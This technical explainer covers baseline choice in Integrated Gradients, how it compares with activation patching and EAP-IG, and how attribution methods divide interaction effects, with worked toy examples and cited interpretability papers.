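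Every reference is a real case, and the procedure involves no random sampling, so another analyst with the same model and data gets the same references. The procedure works poorly when few cases lie near f₀. For example, a confident classifier with equal numbers of two classes has an average output about halfway between them, where there may be almost no examples. The selection then has to include cases that aren't neutral. Hentschel recommends reporting the number of references that remain and their average prediction. Even with real references, switching some features to the values of the case being explained creates hybrids that may be neither neutral nor plausible. The blends along an IG line have the same problem.

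Some researchers define neutrality as maximum uncertainty. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) proposes a maximum-entropy baseline as the one that fits the idea of an uninformative reference. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and it is highest when all possibilities are equally likely. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, aim for maximum entropy in the model's prediction instead of specifying a baseline image. Their method changes the input step by step to make the predicted probabilities more equal, collecting gradients along the way.

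This avoids having to decide whether black or grey means "nothing". But the program may stop before the prediction is fully even, and the scores then add up to the change from that point. It is also unclear what an image that looks equally like a thousand different things would be, or whether the end of such a path resembles anything in the training data.

### Baselines for text

Text has no equivalent of a black image, and how a model treats any of the usual substitutes depends on its training. Setting every word vector to zero is easy, and is meant to show why this text, rather than one with no content, produces the output. But a model that has never received zero vectors may not treat them as empty, as the poor results with them suggested.

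A padding token belongs to the vocabulary, but software normally hides padding from the model's attention, so the token's vector may have had little training and the model's response to a visible row of padding can be arbitrary. GPT-2 has no padding token, so programmers usually substitute its end-of-text marker, which the model associates with the boundary between documents. The question then becomes why the model's output differs from its output after a string of document boundaries, which few people would choose to ask.

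For models trained to fill in hidden words, the mask token is the best of the three. But a text made entirely of masks is very different from normal training inputs, where most words are visible, and it still has the same length as the original.

A contrasting prompt is a real text, and it makes the question explicit. With "The Colosseum is in" as the baseline for "The Eiffel Tower is in", the scores explain why the model prefers "Rome" after the first prompt and "Paris" after the second. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, since otherwise the method compares unrelated words at each position.

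Using a contrasting prompt as the baseline is often uninformative for input tokens. If the two prompts differ in a single token, that token receives the whole change in the output and every other token scores zero, which is predictable without running IG. Contrasting prompts are much more informative inside the network, where the changed token affects activations at many layers and at later positions.

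### Replacement values for activations

Replacing an internal component's output with zero shows what happens if the component produces nothing. In a transformer, attention heads and MLP layers add their outputs to a running total that later layers take as input, so a zero leaves the component out. But a component may add roughly the same vector on every input, and later layers may depend on that vector. Zero replacement removes it along with everything the component computes about the particular input, and the resulting damage can make an unimportant component look essential.

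Mean replacement keeps the constant part, so it measures what the component contributes by responding to this particular input. The result depends on the dataset used to compute the mean. If every prompt in that dataset mentions a landmark, the mean retains information about landmarks, and the component that supplies it appears to do nothing. The mean can also be a value the component never produces, for example when its activations form two separate clusters and the mean falls between them.

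Counterfactual replacement swaps in a component's activation from another prompt, which avoids values the component could never produce. It tests which components carry the difference between the two prompts. The combination of activations may still be abnormal, because one component now represents the Colosseum while the others represent the Eiffel Tower. A measured effect can come from removing the right information or from adding wrong information.

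Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, try to separate these two kinds of damage. They replace the component's activation with one constant a on all inputs, and choose the constant that harms the model least:

Δ = minimum over a of [average loss with the component fixed at a] − [average loss of the intact model]

The loss measures the model's error. Because a constant carries no information about the input, Δ measures how much the model needs the information the component supplies when the remaining layers receive the best constant instead. Any replacement chosen independently of the input increases the loss by at least as much on average, since its average loss is an average over constants and can't be lower than the loss for the best one.

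For example, suppose a component should output 1 for three prompts out of four and 5 for the fourth. The loss is the distance between its output and the correct number, so the intact model has a loss of 0.

| Replacement | Value | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2 |
| Mean | 2 | 1.5 |
| Activation from a randomly drawn prompt | 1 or 5 | 1.5 |
| Optimal constant | 1 | 1 |

Zero replacement makes the component look twice as important as optimal ablation does, because half of the loss of 2 under zero replacement comes from using a poor substitute.

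Finding the constant requires a search for every component, usually by gradient descent, and the result holds only for one dataset and one measure of loss. The best constant may also lie outside the component's normal range, because the search only minimizes loss. The method doesn't work for a single prompt, because the constant could equal the component's actual activation or give an even lower loss, so Δ would be zero or negative for every component.

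### Consistency across layers

Attributing one hidden layer to the next requires a baseline in each. In its post defending IG, Apollo Research considers zero and the dataset mean, but says it has no principled way to choose. Either baseline can make the attributions for neighbouring layers inconsistent with each other.

Suppose a unit in one layer has activation h, which is −1 for half of the inputs and 1 for the other half, and a unit in the next layer computes ReLU(h). The mean of h is 0, and the mean of ReLU(h) is 0.5. On an input where h is 1, IG with the mean of h as the baseline gives the first unit a score of ReLU(1) − ReLU(0) = 1. But the second unit is only 0.5 above its own baseline, the mean of ReLU(h). As in the x² example, the two values differ because the output at the mean input is not the mean output.

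Zero avoids the problem only if every layer turns a zero input into a zero output. A sigmoid unit, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, turns zero into 0.5. Layers also add constants, called biases, to their sums. If one treats a bias as an extra activation that always equals 1, it isn't clear whether its baseline should also be 0.

Taking every layer's baseline from the same real run removes the inconsistency, because passing the first layer's activation on a reference prompt through the next layer gives that layer's activation on the same prompt. Averaging the scores over several reference runs also removes it. In the ReLU example, the references −1 and 1 give scores of 1 and 0, and the average, 0.5, matches the second unit's distance from its mean. Both methods still require choosing which prompts to use.

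A commenter on the post raises the more basic objection that the slope of the function at zero or at the mean is of no interest. This objection is much weaker when the baseline is a state that someone wants to compare with.

### Can a baseline be neutral?

Several of these proposals assume that one can derive the right baseline. The inventors of IG held that most networks have a natural input with a neutral prediction. Hentschel calls his reference distribution "canonical", and Martino and Tschiatschek base theirs on the principle of maximum entropy. They have good reasons to want a derivation. If analysts can choose any baseline, they can try several and publish the map they like, and even honest analysts can get different results from the same model.

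*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, by contrast, treats each baseline as an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing, and it does not name a best one. On this view, a black image is no more neutral than a blurred one, and the two serve different comparisons.

The proposed derivations define "neutral" differently. A screening model might predict a 6 per cent risk for a patient when its average prediction is 2 per cent and the clinic refers patients above 10 per cent. A prediction of 50 per cent would mean complete indecision between sick and healthy. Measured in probabilities, the attribution scores must add up to +4 percentage points relative to the average, −4 relative to the referral threshold and −44 relative to indecision. A patient who asks why her risk is higher than most people's needs the comparison with the average, while one who asks why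 she wasn't referred needs the comparison with the threshold.

Advocates of neutral baselines concede much of this. Hentschel writes in a footnote that any set of references corresponds to some contrastive question, and that the issue is whether the analyst meant to ask it. He also allows a decision threshold in place of the average prediction. Martino and Tschiatschek call their reference a problem-dependent notion of "no evidence" and suggest that one could aim for a tie between two classes instead.

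Fixing the baseline's output doesn't determine the attribution scores either, as the three baselines with an output of 0 showed. Hentschel points out that the full training data and his selection of neutral cases have the same average prediction. But predictions in the full data range from far below that average to far above it, while those for the neutral cases are all close to it. Using one set as the baseline can therefore credit different features than using the other, even though the scores add up to the same total.

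The contrast view therefore seems logically right, since nobody has derived a baseline without first deciding what to compare with. The derivations are still useful after that decision because they turn a vague reference such as "the average patient" into a definite set of cases that another analyst can reproduce.

### A procedure and some checks

The choice can follow the form of the question.

1. Write the question out in full, including the part after "rather than", before looking at any scores.
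2. If the alternative is a specific case, such as another prompt or a healthy version of the scan, use that case as the baseline.
3. If the alternative is a population, draw references from it and average the scores. Say which population it is, and don't replace it with its average member.
4. If the alternative is an output level, such as a threshold or an average prediction, use real cases with outputs near that level.
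5. If the question is how much a model needs an internal component in general, use the mean or the optimal constant over a stated dataset. Use zero only if the model treats zero as "off".

Two checks can then show whether the baseline does what its user intends. The first is to run the model on the baseline and see whether the output matches the baseline's description. If a classifier assigns a "healthy" baseline a 40 per cent probability of disease, the baseline doesn't represent a healthy case for that model. The second is to list the features or components whose actual values are close to their baseline values, since these will score near zero. If an important one is on the list, the user needs a second baseline to answer the question.

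Plotting the output along the line from baseline to input takes little extra work, because IG already evaluates the model at those points. A peak or trough in the middle means that the blended inputs produce responses that neither endpoint produces, and the scores will partly reflect those responses. Researchers who use sampled references can repeat the calculation with a fresh sample and increase the number of references until the ranking stops changing. It also helps to repeat the analysis with another baseline that fits the question equally well, such as a second counterfactual prompt, because conclusions that hold for both baselines are safer to report.

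The appearance of an attribution map is a poor check of whether it reflects the model. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* demonstrates this with handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner encodes the answer. An edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all, outlines the digit and produces a map that people find convincing. Expected Gradients highlights the corner, and removing the corner from the test images confirms that the network relies on it heavily.

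## Giving both methods the same baseline

Once a researcher has chosen a baseline, both methods have to use it, but often they don't. IG commonly starts from zeros, while activation patching usually takes its replacement values from a counterfactual prompt. Their scores can then differ because the methods differ or because the baselines do, and a reader can't tell which from the scores alone.

A model with two hidden activations is enough to separate these causes. Its output is f = 3h₁ + h₁h₂. The activations (h₁, h₂) are (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (1, 0) on the counterfactual prompt, which gives outputs of 8 and 3.

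Noising replaces one activation at a time. Setting h₁ to 1 lowers the output from 8 to 4, and setting h₂ to 0 lowers it from 8 to 6. With a drop counted as positive, the patching scores are (4, 2).

IG uses the slopes, which are 3 + h₂ with respect to h₁ and h₁ with respect to h₂. On the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), h₂ averages 0.5 and h₁ averages 1, so the average slopes are 3.5 and 1. Multiplying by the distances of 2 and 1 gives scores of (7, 1). On the line from the counterfactual values (1, 0) to (2, 1), the average slopes are 3.5 and 1.5. Both distances are 1, so the scores are (3.5, 1.5).

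| Method | Reference | h₁ | h₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching (noising) | counterfactual | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| IG | counterfactual | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Patching (noising) | zero | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| IG | zero | 7 | 1 | 8 |

With a zero baseline, the IG score is 3 higher than the counterfactual patching score for h₁ and 1 lower for h₂. Starting IG from the counterfactual values shrinks both gaps to 0.5. The remaining gaps come from the product h₁h₂, which depends on both activations. Using zero for both methods also aligns the baselines, but it leaves a gap of 1 on each activation because h₁ moves twice as far as it does from the counterfactual baseline.

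### The procedure in order

1. Choose one output metric for both methods.
2. List the components and token positions to score.
3. Compute and save a replacement value for each of them.
4. Choose noising or denoising for the patching runs.
5. Make a helpful component positive in both sets of scores.
6. Decide how to add up and scale the scores.
7. Run IG on the listed components, from the saved replacement values to the clean values.

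The metric comes first because every score is a change in it. Suppose f is the difference between the logits of the only two possible answers. Noising h₁ then lowers the probability of the right answer by about 1.8 percentage points and noising h₂ lowers it by about 0.2, so the effect of h₁ is twice that of h₂ in logits but about eight times as large in probability. Zhang and Nanda found the same problem when they patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL to find where it recalls facts. Their ratio measures how strongly the effect concentrates on the last token of the prompt's subject. With counterfactual prompts, it was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for the logit difference. With random noise added to the word vectors, it was 1.74 and 0.77.

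One metric may not suit every task. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* uses the logit difference when a task has a single right answer. When many answers are right, such as all the verbs that agree with a plural subject, it uses a difference in total probability, because logits aren't normalised and can't just be added up. Methods can still be compared within each task, but the sizes of their scores can't be compared between the two kinds of task.

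The choice of components alone can change a finding. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, scored five language models with EAP-IG and kept the top 10 per cent of units for each of 1,000 examples of a task. They then measured the share of selected units that belonged to a common core, defined as the units selected in at least half of the examples. The median share was 88.6 per cent when the units were attention heads and MLP layers, and 3.9 per cent when they were individual MLP neurons. If one method scores layers and the other scores neurons, a disagreement between them may reflect only the difference in unit size.

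Replacing a component's output affects everything downstream, but a connection score concerns only one place where that output is used. The matching experiment is path patching, where each patch affects a single target component, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain. EAP scores for all the connections leaving a component add up to the component's own attribution patching score, because the slope of the metric with respect to an output is the sum of the slopes at all the places where that output is used. Path-patching effects, however, need not add up to the effect of patching the whole component.

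Token positions are hard to match when the two texts differ in length. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score replies, patches between a preferred and a rejected reply. It cuts the saved activations from one reply to the length of the other and copies them over the positions both replies have. The activations at the eighth token of one reply therefore replace those at the eighth token of the other, whether or not the two tokens play the same role. IG between these replies would have to pair positions the same way.

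The safest way to match replacement values is to save them once and load the same file for both methods, because a label such as "counterfactual" doesn't specify them exactly. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms inside language models, provides eight counterfactuals for a sentence in which Nick, who is out with John, offers someone a nail. One makes John the giver, so "Nick" becomes the right answer. Another makes a third person, Bob, the giver, which leaves no single right answer. To keep comparisons consistent, Mueller and colleagues fix which counterfactual belongs to which input. They argue that the counterfactual largely defines the task.

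A mean baseline has to be chosen with the same care. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) studied a model of the fruit fly's visual system whose wiring follows a map of the real neurons. Averaging a connection's signal over the film the model was watching left information about that film in the average, so the paper used averages from films of patterns moving in other directions. For the main behaviour studied, only about 16 of the 20 most important connections were the same under both kinds of average.

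Reversing the direction can change the size of patching scores but not of IG scores. Swapping the ends of the IG line reverses the sign of every distance and leaves the average slopes unchanged, so the scores only change sign. In the example, denoising starts from (1, 0) and restores one clean value at a time, which gives 6 − 3 = 3 for h₁ and 4 − 3 = 1 for h₂. Noising gives 4 and 2, so a comparison should state the patching direction and preferably report both directions.

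The choice of sign makes no substantive difference, but the notation is easy to misread because L has two meanings. In the formula for the noising effect, L stood for the metric, which falls when one removes a helpful component. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, L is a loss, defined as the metric times −1, so it rises when one removes such a component.

### Adding up and scaling the scores

A component's activation is usually a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its IG score is the sum of distance times average slope over all the numbers. If the patch covers several token positions, the IG score should include all of them. For example, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) takes this sum at each position and then adds up the positions. Taking absolute values before adding breaks completeness, so the result no longer corresponds to patching the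 whole vector.

Averaging over prompts raises a similar problem. Syed and colleagues take the absolute value of each score before averaging over pairs of prompts. A component with effects of +2 on one prompt and −2 on another scores 2 under this rule, but 0 under a signed average. Mueller and colleagues use signed scores to find components that help the model, and absolute scores to find components with any strong effect. A comparison of two methods has to apply the same rule to both.

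Many papers also rescale their patching effects. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of how language models solve small logic problems, calibrates the logit difference to keep scores between 0 and 1. The IG scores then need to be divided by the same number. In the example, dividing by the total change of 5 turns the patching scores into (0.8, 0.4) and the IG scores into (0.7, 0.3).

The choice of divisor can greatly change the size of the effects. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* reports that when GPT-2 small has to name the country for a given capital, its average logit difference is 6.12 on clean prompts and −6.72 on counterfactual ones. Dividing by the clean value makes every effect about twice as large as dividing by the full change of 12.84. Divisors close to zero are a bigger problem. Dhawan divides by the clean output, which was as low as 0.015 for one behaviour in one of the models, and warns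 that some of the resulting effects are unreliable.

The result also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose a component accounts for 1 out of a total change of 1 on one prompt, and for 0 out of 9 on another. The average of the two shares is 0.5, but the average effect divided by the average change is 0.1.

### A path that reproduces patching exactly

IG can match noising exactly if only one component moves. Write c for the clean values and r for the replacement values. Let component i follow

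hᵢ(α) = rᵢ + α(cᵢ − rᵢ), for α from 0 to 1

while every other component stays at its clean value. The IG score on this path is

(cᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂hᵢ) dα = ∫₀¹ (df/dα) dα = f(c) − f(c with hᵢ = rᵢ)

The two equalities follow from the chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus, as in the proof of completeness, except that here only hᵢ varies. The right-hand side is the drop in output from noising component i, so the two scores are equal however curved f is.

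In the example, h₂ stays at 1 while h₁ moves from 1 to 2. The slope is 3 + 1 = 4 throughout, so the score is 4. When h₂ moves, h₁ stays at 2, so the slope and the score are both 2. If the other component stays at its counterfactual value instead, the same calculation gives the denoising scores, 3 and 1.

The first equality fails on the usual joint path because h₁ and h₂ change together. As h₁ moves from 1 to 2, h₂ rises from 0 to 1, and the slope for h₁ rises from 3 to 4. IG averages these slopes to 3.5. Most of them come from states where h₂ is still partly at its counterfactual value, and the noising run for h₁ contains no such state.

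In a real network, patching a component also changes the components downstream of it. The matching one-component path therefore overwrites component i with a blend during the clean run and lets everything downstream recompute. The identity still holds if the slope includes the effects that pass through those later components.

Syed and colleagues plotted the metric along one-component paths for several connections where attribution patching had done badly. The curves bent, so the slope at the clean end overestimated the full effect. The average slope along each curve would have given the effect exactly.

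The identity is useful for testing code. A researcher can run one-component IG with many steps on a few components and compare the scores with the noising effects. If they differ by more than numerical error, the two programs are probably using different references, metrics or signs. The identity doesn't save computing time, because a single patching run gives the same number. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components, so running IG with five steps on each would take more than 160,000 forward and backward passes.

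### How EAP-IG works

EAP-IG, the method from *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, already takes its baseline from a counterfactual prompt. It scores the connection from a component u to a later component v as follows.

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of u, which is zᵤ on the clean prompt and z′ᵤ on the counterfactual one.
2. Blend the word vectors of the two prompts, using a fraction k/m of the clean ones.
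3. Run the model on the blend, letting every layer compute its activations as usual, and use a backward pass to find the slope of the loss L at the input of v.
4. Repeat for k = 1 to m and average the slopes.
5. Multiply the average by the change in the output of u.

As a formula, with z and z′ for the word vectors of the whole clean and counterfactual prompts:

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) × Σₖ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)) / ∂(input of v)

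Because L is minus the metric, a connection that helps the model gets a positive score. As with attribution patching, the amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of connections, but it grows with the number of steps. The paper uses five steps, and on the three tasks it checked, every setting above two steps worked about equally well. The paper suggests this may be because clean and counterfactual activations lie close together, or because the method doesn't need an accurate integral.

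Using few steps can still distort a comparison with patching. The blends include the clean prompt, at k = m, but never the counterfactual prompt. In the example, with h₁ and h₂ as the blended inputs, five steps give (3.6, 1.6) instead of the exact (3.5, 1.5). One step gives (4, 2), since EAP-IG with one step is plain EAP. These match the noising scores because f is linear in each activation separately. Using fewer steps therefore brings the scores closer to patching in this example, but only because the integral is less accurate. Dhawan takes slopes at the midpoints of 20 steps, which would give exactly (3.5, 1.5).

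*Have Faith in Faithfulness* also tries averaging just two slopes, one from the clean prompt and one from the counterfactual. In the example, the slopes are 4 and 3 for h₁ and 2 and 1 for h₂, so the result is again (3.5, 1.5). A strongly curved model could behave differently between the two prompts, and this average would not capture that.

### Blending inputs or blending activations

EAP-IG blends the word vectors and runs the network on the result to get the later activations. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* describes a variant by Marks and colleagues that blends the components' own activations instead. Mueller and colleagues call the two versions EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations. Both start and end at the same clean and counterfactual activations, but they pass through different states in between.

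Suppose a model has one input x, one hidden activation h = x² and the output f = h². The counterfactual input is 0 and the clean input is 1, so h and f also go from 0 to 1. Halfway along the input path, x is 0.5 and h is 0.25, whereas halfway along the activation path, h is 0.5.

The slope of f with respect to h is 2h. If one blends activations, h equals α, so the average slope is 1 and the score is 1, which matches the patching effect. If one blends inputs, h equals α², so the average slope and the score are both 2/3. This score is a third lower than the patching effect, even though both paths have the same endpoints and there is only one component.

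Along the path, h moves slowly at first, where the slope is small, and quickly later, where the slope is large. The loss arises because EAP-IG-inputs multiplies the average slope by the total change in h, as if h moved at a steady speed. Weighting each slope by the speed of h at that point, as conductance does, brings the score back to 1. Without this weighting, EAP-IG-inputs scores for a layer need not add up to the change in the output.

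Blending activations follows the replacement values more closely but takes more compute. It has to handle the layers one at a time, so with five steps a 32-layer model needs about 160 passes instead of five. All the components in one layer are blended together while earlier layers stay clean, so that layer's component scores add up to the effect of patching all its components at once. This is usually not the full difference between the two prompts, because clean information from earlier layers can bypass the patched components.

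Blending every layer at once would be faster, but it changes the path. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* found this shortcut in the code of AutoCircuit, a software package by Miller and colleagues. The code blends each component's current output with its counterfactual value, but that output already reflects the blending in earlier layers. If every layer passed on its input unchanged, a halfway blend would be half clean in the first layer, a quarter clean in the second and an eighth clean in the third.

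Sometimes the path can't start at the word vectors. Cheng and colleagues study steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's hidden state at one layer, for instance to make the model refuse a request. The steered and unsteered runs have the same input text, so blending their word vectors changes nothing. The researchers instead start the path at the steering layer and add the vector in ten equal steps, so each blend is a state that weaker steering could produce. They score only the connections from that layer onwards, since the two runs are identical before it.

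Dhawan replaces the signals that connections carry, and had to design a path for that. The fly model has 604 classes of connection, each with its own strength. For zero replacement, IG scales all the strengths from zero up to their trained values. For other replacement values, Dhawan's path is

w(α) = αw and x(α) = x + (1 − α)R

where w stands for the strengths, x for the other input to the neurons and R for the sum of all the replacement signals. At α = 0 every connection delivers its replacement signal, and at α = 1 the trained network runs as normal. Dhawan points out that this path moves all 604 connections together, so even with a matched reference it is not the same as 604 separate one-connection paths.

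### The same prompts at different layers

Two methods can use the same pair of prompts and still measure different things, because the prompts don't determine the layer at which each method computes attributions. Suppose a text has two token positions with inputs x₁ and x₂. A middle layer adds the first position's input to the second, so that h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₁ + x₂. The output is h₂. The clean input is (1, 5) and the counterfactual is (0, 5).

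IG on the inputs gives (1, 0), because only the first token differs. Patching the middle layer gives (0, 1), because the output depends only on the second position. The rankings are opposite but both correct, because IG shows where the difference between the prompts entered the model and patching shows where the information was by the middle layer.

Attention heads copy information this way in language models. Information about the Eiffel Tower may have reached the final word, "in", by a middle layer. Patching that position can then restore "Paris", but IG on the inputs gives "in" a score of zero because both prompts have the same word there. To compare the methods, one has to either run IG on the middle layer's activations, which gives (0, 1) in the example, or patch the word vectors.

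For the same reason, one shouldn't add up scores from successive layers. In the example, the input scores and the middle-layer scores each sum to 1, so adding them gives 2, but the output changed by only 1.

### Common mismatches

Most mismatches are easy to fix once someone notices them. Pairs of numbers in the table are scores for h₁ and h₂ in the example f = 3h₁ + h₁h₂.

| Mismatch | Result | Remedy |
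|---|---|---|
| IG from zero beside counterfactual patching | (7, 1) against (4, 2) | Start IG from the counterfactual activations |
| Activation times gradient beside counterfactual patching | (8, 2) against (4, 2) | Subtract the counterfactual activation before multiplying |
| Denoising beside noising | (3, 1) against (4, 2) | Use one direction, or report both |
| Probability beside logit difference | Ratio of about 8 to 1 against 2 to 1 | Recompute both from one metric |
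| Scaled scores beside unscaled ones | (0.7, 0.3) against (4, 2) | Divide both by the same change |
| Input-level IG beside middle-layer patching | Credit at different token positions | Score the same layer with both |

A difference in baselines can look like a difference between methods. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* says plain EAP fails because of saturation, but its formula for plain EAP also lacks the counterfactual baseline that its EAP-IG has. In the example, the two formulas give h₁ scores of 8 and 3.5. Subtracting the counterfactual value first would reduce the 8 to 4, so averaging the gradients accounts for only 0.5 of the 4.5 gap. The paper's formula may be shorthand for code that does subtract, but anyone who implements it as written and compares it with EAP-IG will be changing both the baseline and the method.

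The reference can also change between finding components and testing them. Li and Subramani score components against counterfactual prompts, but test the selected ones by setting them to zero. A component that behaves identically on the original and counterfactual prompts gets an EAP-IG score of zero, yet removing its output may still break the model. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the experiments with mean replacement, so the results are less likely to depend on the choice of zero. But neither test uses the counterfactual values that determined the scores, so neither directly checks whether the scores predict the effects of counterfactual patching.

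## Why aligned methods still divide credit differently

Patching still gave h₁ a score of 4 and IG gave it 3.5 when the baseline, metric and components were aligned. Both scores were exact, and the gap came from the product h₁h₂. Choosing baselines more carefully cannot remove this kind of disagreement, which can be large enough to reverse a ranking.

### When the components act separately

Suppose the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each component:

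f = g₁(h₁) + g₂(h₂) + … + gₙ(hₙ)

Let cᵢ be the clean value of component i and rᵢ its replacement value. Noising component i changes only gᵢ, so the score is gᵢ(cᵢ) − gᵢ(rᵢ). Denoising gives the same score because the patch doesn't change what the other functions contribute. IG moves all the components at once, but the slope with respect to hᵢ depends only on hᵢ, so the other components' values don't affect the score. Baseline Shapley values, which use a single baseline, average over every order of switching the components, and here the order makes no difference. For example, if f = h₁² + h₂³ and the components go from (0, 0) to (3, 2), all four methods give scores of 9 and 8.

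The separate functions can have any amount of curvature, which is a problem here only for first-order estimates such as attribution patching. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) states the result for IG and Baseline Shapley, and it covers every additive model whose parts are differentiable almost everywhere.

A trained network rarely has this form exactly, even when the function it approximates does. Feng and colleagues trained ReLU networks on 10,000 simulated examples of an additive function of five variables. IG and Baseline Shapley agree on the true function, but they gave somewhat different scores for the fitted networks, because a network that approximates a sum can still contain interactions. Feng and colleagues judge the differences to be small, but they report them as raw values, not relative to the size of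 the scores.

### Splitting the change into interaction terms

To see what each method does with an interaction, one can split the output change into terms that belong to particular sets of components. Take components from a single layer, so that a researcher can set each of them independently. Let v(S) be the output when the components in the set S have their clean values and all the others have their replacement values. With two components there are four such outputs, and three terms:

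D(1) = v(1) − v(none)

D(2) = v(2) − v(none)

D(1,2) = v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none)

D(1) and D(2) are what each component does alone, starting from the baseline. D(1,2) is the interaction, the part of the change that appears only when both have their clean values. For larger sets the definition is

D(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

where |S| is the number of components in S. Game theorists call D(S) the Harsanyi dividend, after John Harsanyi. The terms for all the non-empty sets add up to the full output change, f(c) − f(r).

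Three of the methods are simple sums of these terms:

- Noising component i removes every term that contains i, so its score is the sum of D(S) over all sets S containing i.
- Denoising component i adds only the term that needs nothing else, so its score is D(i).
- Baseline Shapley gives component i an equal share of each term that contains it, so its score is the sum of D(S)/|S|.

Averaging over orders splits each term D(S) equally among the members of S, because D(S) enters the output when the last member of S switches on, and in a random order every member is equally likely to be last. Noising measures the effect of component i when it switches on after all the other components, and denoising measures its effect when it switches on first.

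*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a room classifier. Its score for "study room" is 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is absent. When all three objects are present, the score is 5 higher than for the baseline, an empty room. The book alone contributes 3 of this increase, and the three objects together contribute the other 2.

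| Method | Book | Desk | Lamp | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Denoising | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Baseline Shapley | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 5 |

Noising counts the shared term three times and denoising leaves it out. With two components, Baseline Shapley is halfway between noising and denoising, but with three or more it may not be. The halfway point for the book would be 4.

Computing exact Baseline Shapley scores requires the output for every combination of components. With 20 components, that takes more than a million runs per prompt, whereas noising takes 21.

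### What IG does with an interaction

The scores in the table depend only on outputs at the "corners", states in which every component has either its clean or its replacement value. IG follows the diagonal between two opposite corners, so it also depends on the function's behavior along that line.

Deng and colleagues derive IG's shares by expanding the function around the baseline as a Taylor series, a sum of powers and products of the distances that the components have moved. A term involving two components is a constant times d₁ᵃ × d₂ᵇ, where d₁ and d₂ are the distances and a and b are whole numbers. At a fraction α of the way along the IG line, the term has reached α^(a + b) of its final value. By the chain rule, component 1 causes a/(a + b) of the term's growth at every point on the line, and component 2 causes the rest, so IG divides each term in proportion to the exponents. In the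 study room all the exponents are 1, so the division is equal and IG agrees with Baseline Shapley. For x₁²x₂x₃², IG gives the three variables 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5 of the term, while Baseline Shapley gives each 1/3.

The exponents can reverse a ranking. For f = x₁x₂² + 0.2x₁, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the output is 0.2 when only x₁ is on, 0 when only x₂ is on, and 1.2 when both are on. So D(1) = 0.2, D(2) = 0 and D(1,2) = 1.

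| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Denoising | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Baseline Shapley | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| IG | 0.533 | 0.667 | 1.2 |

Every method based on the corners ranks x₁ first. IG ranks x₂ first because it gives x₂ two thirds of the interaction, or 0.667. It gives x₁ the other third, which together with the 0.2 makes 0.533. The rankings differ even though the baselines match and all the scores are exact.

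Replacing x₂² with x₂ in this function would change nothing at the corners, since 0 and 1 are their own squares, so no patching experiment between these two states could detect the change. The IG attributions, however, would change to (0.7, 0.5). That sensitivity is useful if x₂ is an activation that varies smoothly from prompt to prompt, because the square then reflects how the model uses it. If x₂ is practically always 0 or 1, the IG ranking depends on the function's behaviour at intermediate values that x₂ rarely if ever takes.

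IG can also give components non-zero scores when no patch between the two states changes the output. The function x₁(1 − x₁)x₂ is 0 at all four corners of the same square, so noising, denoising and Baseline Shapley all give 0. IG gives −1/6 to x₁ and +1/6 to x₂.

### Components that can replace each other

The interaction in the last table was positive because x₂ contributed nothing without x₁. Components with redundant effects have a negative interaction. For example, with f = min(1, x₁ + x₂), again at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), either component alone raises the output to its maximum of 1. D(1) and D(2) are therefore both 1, and D(1,2) is −1, which removes the double count.

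| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Baseline Shapley | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| IG | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Along the IG line, the output rises until both components reach 0.5 and then stays flat, so the average slope for each is 1/2. The Taylor rule doesn't work for this function, because a series around the baseline can't reproduce the kink at the ceiling. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with ReLU networks and use smooth approximations of them. This difficulty doesn't affect the terms D(S), which depend only on the outputs at the corners.

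A language model would behave like this if two attention heads could each supply "Paris" strongly enough without the other. Noising either head changes nothing, because the other head, which interpretability researchers call a backup, still supplies the answer. The same happens in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit, where C needs only one of A and B. A researcher who discards every component with a noising score near zero will discard both heads and lose the behaviour. Denoising instead credits each head with the whole effect and doesn't show that restoring the second adds nothing once the first is restored.

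Some backups might contribute only when the main head fails. Let x₁ be what the main head supplies and x₂ what the backup could supply. If the backup adds only the shortfall, the output is x₁ + max(0, x₂ − x₁), which equals max(x₁, x₂). IG and Baseline Shapley can differ greatly on this function, which Feng and colleagues single out because it arises naturally in ReLU networks.

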